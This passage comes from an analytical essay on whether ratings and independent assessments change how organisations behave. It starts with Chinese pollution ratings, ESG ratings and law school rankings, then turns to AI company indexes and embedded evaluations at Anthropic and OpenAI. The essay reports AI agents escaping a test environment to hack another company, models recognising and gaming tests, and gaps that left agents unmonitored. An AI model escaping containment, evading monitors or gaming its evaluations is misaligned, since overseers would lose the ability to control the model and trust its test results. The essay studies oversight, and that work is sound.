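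Public anger doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The researchers found no consistent rise in news stories or social media posts about pollution in the rated cities. They also interviewed 20 city officials, none of whom described significant public pressure. Only half of the officials from rated cities had heard of the index, but all 20 said higher levels of government were telling them to disclose more.

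Anderson and colleagues think the index worked by making it cheaper for higher officials, who influence promotions, to see which cities were disobeying. Scoring one city took about a week of one person's time. In their model, the central government checks a city only if it expects to gain more than the check costs, which leads to this result:

share of cities that disobey = cost of checking a city ÷ gain from catching a disobedient one

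If a check costs the government 2 and catching a disobedient city is worth 5 to it, then 40 per cent of cities disobey. If fewer did, checking would no longer be worth the cost, the government would stop, and cities would go back to ignoring the rules. If a private group's scores cut the cost of a check to 1, the share of cities that disobey falls to 20 per cent. A rater with no power over cities can therefore change their behaviour by helping someone who has that power.

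Another Chinese trial supports this explanation. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021), in *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action*, studied volunteers who monitored dirty urban rivers and canals for a non-governmental group. Pollution fell when the group sent the results to local and provincial authorities. Posters informing the public had no detectable effect.

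### Cleaner air in the rated cities

*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same 50 cities until 2020 to test whether the index reduced pollution or only led cities to improve their websites. The rated cities cut their levels of fine particles (PM2.5) by 9.6 per cent compared with the unrated cities. Satellite readings also showed an improvement, so the cities had not simply tampered with their monitors. The researchers estimated that the cleaner air prevented about 2,000 deaths a year in the 25 rated cities.

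Local officials seem to have become stricter with factories. Rated cities carried out 90 per cent more inspections than unrated ones, and large factories there exceeded their emission limits on about 37 per cent fewer days, although that estimate is imprecise. Most of the improvement came from the quarter of factories that had broken the limits most often. But the inspection records begin only in 2017, so they don't show whether the two groups of cities carried out similar numbers of inspections before the trial.

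Air quality was not part of the published score, so cleaner air is better evidence of real improvement than a higher score. Liu and colleagues attribute the cleaner air to the cities' greater openness, but the trial randomly assigned only the ratings. Officials who felt watched might have inspected more factories even if they had published nothing new. This distinction matters less to a private group deciding whether to rate cities, because the rating led to cleaner air either way.

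### Environmental ratings of companies

KLD, an American research firm, rated companies' environmental and social records for investors who wanted to avoid the worst performers. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies around the time that KLD extended its ratings to more of them. According to Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, companies that received a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies that were unrated or had better ratings.

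KLD's decision to expand was outside the companies' control, which makes this evidence more convincing than a study of companies that volunteered for a rating. But KLD did not give out poor ratings at random. The companies that got them may have had more pollution to cut, or may just have had an unusually bad year.

Sharkey and Bromley found that companies often polluted less when KLD rated more of their peers, though this varied with the company's own rating, its local rules and its competitors. They suggest that even an unrated company might respond, because its managers copy rated competitors or expect to be rated next. If so, comparing rated and unrated companies would understate the effect of ratings, as may have happened in the Chinese trial.

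Companies can also improve a rating without improving anything else. In *Do Corporations Care about ESG Ratings?*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2023) examined what happened when Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, changed the weights of its criteria. When the weight of a criterion rose by one percentage point, companies' scores on it rose by about 14 per cent in the same month, which is hardly enough time to clean up a factory. The researchers found little sign that these gains predicted lower toxic releases over the next two years, and no sign that they predicted fewer scandals in the news.

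The gains were largest on criteria that measured preparedness, many of which a company could meet by writing a policy. Sustainalytics also sent companies a draft of their rating and invited comments. This can correct mistakes, but it favours companies that put more effort into arguing for a better score.

### Law schools and their ranking

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* can't punish a law school, but applicants and employers use its ranking. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland interviewed 137 law school administrators and teachers about the ranking. According to the ABA Journal, most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their position, and many spent heavily to compete with one another. Sharkey and Bromley describe how schools condemned the ranking at first but then turned to whatever would raise their position, even when the benefit to students was less clear.

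Schools spent some of this effort responding to changes in rank that were due to chance. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, studied law school admissions and concluded that the ranking magnified small, statistically random differences between schools. A school that drops a few places by chance may attract weaker applicants the next year and so become weaker. Interviews can't show how much the schools would have changed without a ranking, but they do show that administrators considered it even in trivial decisions.

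The Chinese index, KLD's ratings and the law school ranking each had an audience that the rated organisation depended on: higher officials, investors, or applicants and employers. It is less clear who that audience is for ratings of AI companies.

### Transparency scores for AI companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Academic researchers assess each company on 100 indicators, including the data and computing power used to build a model, its risks, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose sharply in the second edition and fell back in the third.

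| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, which could include new disclosures |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; researchers gathered the rest |

In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, which could include information they had never published. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main model. The companies prepared these reports for the index, so it clearly helped to bring this information out. But they could earn points for new disclosures without changing how they built or tested their models, as several did by clarifying that they had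 not used human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 happened partly because the researchers substantially revised the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. IÉSEG's *ESG performance*, an article from a French business school, describes a similar change in ESG ratings. When the rater MSCI changed its method in 2010, some companies' scores rose and others fell, although their practices had stayed the same.

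The mix of companies changed too. The 2025 edition was the first to include xAI, which scored 14, and leaving it out would raise the average from 41 to 43.

Some of the fall was real, because companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores fell by very different amounts: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators may have been harder for some companies than for others, and Mistral was one of the six that did not submit a report. The researchers could have separated the effect of the new indicators from that of reduced disclosure by also scoring the 2025 companies on the old indicators.

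Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low score but have little reason to lead. This fits the evidence from KLD's ratings and the Wisconsin hospitals, where poor performers responded most. However, five middling scores are weak evidence of the companies' motives. These companies may also have more trade secrets to protect.

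The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask their suppliers more questions than consumers do, which would give these companies a commercial reason to be open. The index can't show whether customers noticed the scores.

### Grades for safety

A company can be open about a dangerous model, so a high transparency score doesn't mean that its models are safe. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself. This edition, published in July, is the fourth since November 2024. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety, meaning companies' plans to prevent catastrophes such as losing control of advanced AI.

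The institute collects published documents and surveys the companies, but its graders don't work inside the companies. Seven experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute publishes the average but not the individual grades, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. If one expert raises a grade from D to B, the average rises by almost a third of a grade (2 ÷ 7). A small change between editions could therefore come from a single expert or a change in the panel.

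Anthropic had the highest overall grade in July 2026, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same three had led the previous edition, in December 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− for existential safety, and most got a D or lower.

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. These were the four highest-ranked companies, so a high rank did not mean that a company was keeping its earlier promises. A company can lower its standards and still rank first if its competitors remain worse. A slightly better grade is also unlikely to persuade a company to pause alone if it expects to lose ground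 by doing so.

The Future of Life Institute has its own views on what AI companies should do. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. One of the seven graders founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The index recommends that Anthropic restore its pause commitments, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their public policy positions consistent with what they say about safety. These views don't make the grades wrong, but a reader who thinks it would be a mistake for one company to pause alone might rank the companies differently.

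### Marks for written promises

Other raters judge companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks, known as safety frameworks. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published scores for 12 of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

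A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This comparison is useful because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best practices scored 75 per cent there, while the median was 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, although other industries have long used it. In risk analysis the combined best practices reached only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require.

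These scores measure companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a company could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs. Cornaggia and Cornaggia saw the fastest gains on this kind of criterion. Most frameworks used vague phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

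### What a trend in scores can't show

If AI companies' grades rise over the next few years, the rise alone will not show that the ratings caused it. In China, a researcher who followed only the rated cities would have credited publication with 13.5 points instead of 7. AI companies also have other reasons to change. The AI Safety Index notes that five of them published new or fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta was one of the five, so its rise to fourth place could be due more to those deadlines than to the ratings.

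Falling grades would not prove that ratings are useless either, because the leading companies might have abandoned more of their promises if nobody had graded them.

Researchers would need similar unrated companies to settle the matter, and there are hardly any. The index already covers many of the best-known developers, and smaller companies face different pressures. Even if a rater kept some grades secret, as in the study in China, a comparison among nine companies could detect only a large effect.

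Comparing criteria within each company may be more practical. SaferAI's method produces 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. A rater could publish the scores on a random half of the criteria, keep the rest private, and see whether companies improved their frameworks more on the published half. Because of the multitasking problem, companies might neglect the unpublished criteria to work on the published ones, which would make publication look more effective than it was. The test would also need evidence of what companies do, since a company can improve its framework without changing its practices.

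## Published assessments of frontier AI developers

Outside graders can score only what AI companies reveal, and the companies write most of it themselves. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and how the company tested it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In both cases, the company chooses what to test and what to report.

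Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 illustrates why an outside check is useful. The company concluded, partly from an internal survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the report. It thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

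METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, so it published two reviews, one of the version it first received and one that anticipated the changes. It advised readers to use the first. Without that review, readers of the corrected report might never have learned what had been wrong with it. In March, METR had also published two reviews of an Anthropic report on sabotage, which the company revised between February and March.

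### Tests before release and work inside the company

AI companies also let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and lets outside teams use their own methods. *Updates* lists METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. In most such tests, evaluators send the model tasks from outside the company and study what it does, without inspecting the company's internal practices.

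Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains what these tests miss in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a test just before release can come too late. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

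In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, staff and records. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare this with on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They say the first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves).

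AI companies have so far given evaluators access voluntarily. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR this access, and it also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

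### How much the public sees

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure after an embedded assessment. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses a tenth of its agents' most dangerous actions:

| Level of disclosure | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place |
| A statement that a review occurred | An outside group examined the company's monitoring |
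| A summary report | The monitoring has significant gaps |
| A detailed report | How the evaluator tested the monitoring, how often it failed, how certain the result is and which recommendations the company has not yet acted on |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether the removed material mattered. The company would then publish a plan stating which recommendations it intended to adopt.

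### METR's report on Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline requests for information, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

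METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with the terms of its publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR was able to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

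METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of calculation gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. That guess is harder to assess because Anthropic withheld some of the evidence METR used to weigh possible explanations.

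Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the agreement let Anthropic remove anything not already public, which covers much more than the kind of information it described. Readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary.

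An evaluator who has seen the full text can check the redactions for readers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it read the unredacted version and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. However, Anthropic had written that report, whereas the November redactions were to METR's own work.

British MPs have tried to see the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding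 it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for the full report by 11 December.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The groups published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

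OpenAI could redact information from the investigators' report, and METR could tell readers about the redactions. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement does not include OpenAI's reasons for the redactions.

The limits on the investigation mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and the three investigators worked on site for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues add that they could not question the model involved or directly access relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The only account of what happened before and after that week is OpenAI's own report.

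### OpenAI's programme of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its description of their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

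Apollo and Transluce have made their terms public, Apollo in posts on social media and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
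| What the evaluator may say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a computer log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know something was missing, but not whether it was an embarrassing fact or a mistaken rumour.

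The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is a larger gap, because a main purpose of embedded assessment is to examine models that the public can't use. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors will see findings that the public can't. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs.

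Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, which may discourage employees from raising complaints about the company.

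EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

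OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These answers are reasonable for a pilot, but they will be less convincing if the fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027 has the same limits.

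### What happened after METR's reports

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

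METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November with METR's main assessment, agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Brinsa reports that METR thought describing the speed-up as about 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

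Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement came five days after METR's reports, but that doesn't prove that publication caused it. Anthropic had known since August that its speed-up might exceed a factor of 2. It also saw METR's findings before publication, to decide what to redact, so a confidential report might have had the same effect. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate legal reason to tell investors about important risks. The reason Anthropic gave for the announcement concerned future models, while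 METR's criticism concerned its July models. Publicity may have affected the timing, but no similar company received the same findings in private for comparison.

Anthropic may since have taken a larger step by pausing the release of its next frontier model. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that on 30 November an MP asked the government about Anthropic's decision to do so. The minister's answer on 3 December neither confirmed a pause nor gave a reason for one. The exchange is therefore not evidence that METR's report led to a pause.

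The clearest fixes followed findings that METR first gave to Anthropic privately. In its March assessment, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR described the exercise publicly, according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised METR's post. The company therefore didn't need bad press to make those repairs, although it may have worked faster because it knew that METR would publish. The changes to the February risk report also began before METR's review was public. In October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar three-week exercise.

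An assessment can also produce both private and public reports. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could include in a public report, but had no editorial control over the public report itself. Each company could therefore learn about its own weaknesses in more detail than METR could safely publish.

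### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to undergo an independent audit or publish an auditor's findings.

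In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that, with some exceptions, the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Companies send their full reports on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information, so the public may never see an evaluator's detailed findings.

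Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use outside evaluators. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. But the audit clause that Charnock and colleagues quote requires developers to hire an auditor and doesn't itself make the findings public. The audit also covers compliance with the law, so a company could pass it by following a weak framework.

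## How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Even if every assessment of an AI company were public, the company might not respond as hospitals and factories have. In the earlier studies, an organisation's response depended on who could understand the result, who had influence over the organisation, and how well anyone could measure its performance.

### Who would act on a bad result

Families could use star ratings to choose a nursing home, and the relative who moved there benefited directly. A business that switches to a safer AI company doesn't get the same protection, because a catastrophe involving another AI company's model could still harm it. In this respect, an AI company is more like a chemical plant, which endangers neighbours who buy nothing from it. Customers have more reason to switch over faults that affect them directly, such as buggy code or stolen data, but those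 faults may reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe.

Concern for their reputation probably led the Wisconsin hospitals to improve, and AI companies may care about theirs too. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect companies to want to look "best in class", especially when a competitor visibly handles its internal models more responsibly. But a hospital doesn't fall behind its competitors by treating emergency patients better, while an AI company may fall behind by delaying a model. Embarrassment is therefore more likely to lead to easy fixes than to long delays. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its AI agents unmonitored, according to Charnock and colleagues, and METR had reported that bug privately. OpenAI slowed its development for a time in 2026, at great cost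 by its own account, but only after its agents had hacked another company.

The Chinese pollution index worked because higher officials could use it to discipline cities. In the American states that regulate AI companies, a poor assessment brings no automatic penalty. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want insurers and government buyers to put some of the pressure on companies. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI systems, and specify that frontier AI companies need explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that charged more after a bad audit would give the company a financial reason to improve, even if no customer read the report.

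### What there is to measure

About three in every 100 bypass patients in New York died, and even with that many deaths, the state's reports couldn't reliably distinguish between most surgeons. The catastrophes that worry AI evaluators have never happened. A company with a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with about 99 per cent for a company with a tenth of that annual risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell which company was riskier.

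Lesser incidents are more common. Charnock and colleagues list cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems during testing. But counts of such incidents can be misleading. Anthropic at first failed to notice its own incidents, and a company that looks less carefully will report fewer, just as the nursing homes that left out the most falls had the lowest published fall rates.

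Evaluators can avoid this problem by creating the events they want to count. If they plant 200 dangerous actions and a company's monitoring misses 20, the true miss rate is probably between 6 and 15 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish the company from one that misses 30 per cent. However, the planted actions may not resemble what a capable model would try.

AI companies are harder to compare than hospitals, which can at least be compared on deaths. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that a good score on a test of a model's behaviour may only mean that the model learned in training to game the test. There are also few companies to compare, and only four took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

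Researchers could check nursing homes' figures against hospital bills, but few outside records show what happens inside an AI company. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

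Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical.

Evaluators who work inside a company can find flaws that a questionnaire would probably miss. During its first embedded assessment, METR discovered that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

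### How AI companies could game an assessment

An AI company could keep its riskiest models or practices out of an assessment, much as some surgeons avoided the riskiest patients. Other tactics resemble inflating results and neglecting unmeasured work. Some of the behaviour in this table has already happened, but none of it proves that a company set out to deceive.

| Tactic | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
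|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the scope | OpenAI limited the investigation of its July hack to one week of events | A company sets limits to hide a problem it knows about |
| Choosing the evaluator | Companies choose who assesses them | They replace strict evaluators with lenient ones |
| Choosing the moment | Companies have agreed to one-off reviews | They agree more readily when they expect good results |
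| Inflating self-reported figures | Anthropic publicly put its speed-up below a factor of 2, but privately thought it might be higher | It deliberately understated the figure |
| Tuning to known tests | Some models recognise tests | Developers train models to pass particular safety tests |
| Rewriting thresholds | Four leading companies weakened or dropped promises to pause | They did so to protect a rating |
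| Keeping models internal | Companies use some models internally for months or never release them | They hold models back to avoid assessment |
| Neglecting what nobody assesses | No clear case | Companies move safety staff to whatever evaluators will examine |

A model can become harder to test even if its developer isn't trying to game the tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during training meant to improve its abilities. They also describe a severely misaligned experimental Anthropic model that readily joined in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated tests had not detected the misalignment.

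Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to protect their test questions just as developers need to protect their trade secrets. But readers can't judge the quality of a secret test. An evaluator could publish old questions after replacing them, although changing the questions would make scores harder to compare over time.

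Keeping models internal may be the most important of these tactics, because many tests take place only when a company plans a release. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an article about AI that speeds up its own development, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of its internal models make that argument much harder to defend. A rule that applies only to released models would leave the same kind of gap as the greenhouse gas rule that exempted small power plants, except that the exempt models may be the most powerful ones.

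### How much to publish

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't show whether a frontier AI company deserves trust, because many relevant details have to stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal models. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would see everything. They also propose standard terms for audits and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones.

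They also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and has them rely less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, because a summary can omit too much. A company might press to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. With the evidence published, outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster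 AI, could help set standards, and readers could tell a thorough evaluator from one that is friendly to the company.

Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could study sensitive details of how a company trains its models and report only the conclusion. This would protect the company's secrets, but readers would have to trust the reviewer. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions in its November report on Anthropic already left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

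Detailed publication faces serious objections besides commercial secrecy. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious users. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that attackers, or a misaligned model, could use a description of a company's safeguards to evade those safeguards. They also warn that competitors might speed up their own AI research if they learned that a company had shifted much of its computing to internal use. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

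Most of these objections concern technical details. A company can reveal that its monitoring missed 10 per cent of planted actions, and that it has since fixed the fault, without explaining how to get past the monitoring. The concern about competitors is harder to answer, because METR's headline finding about Anthropic's pace could alarm them even without the redacted evidence.

Publication might also discourage companies from looking for problems. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI company might fear a similar order. Charnock and colleagues point out that when assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. In theory, the public should hold the other companies' silence against them, but only if people are suspicious enough. A law requiring every large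 developer to undergo assessment would remove the advantage of refusing, though companies could still avoid writing down what they find.

### The aviation model

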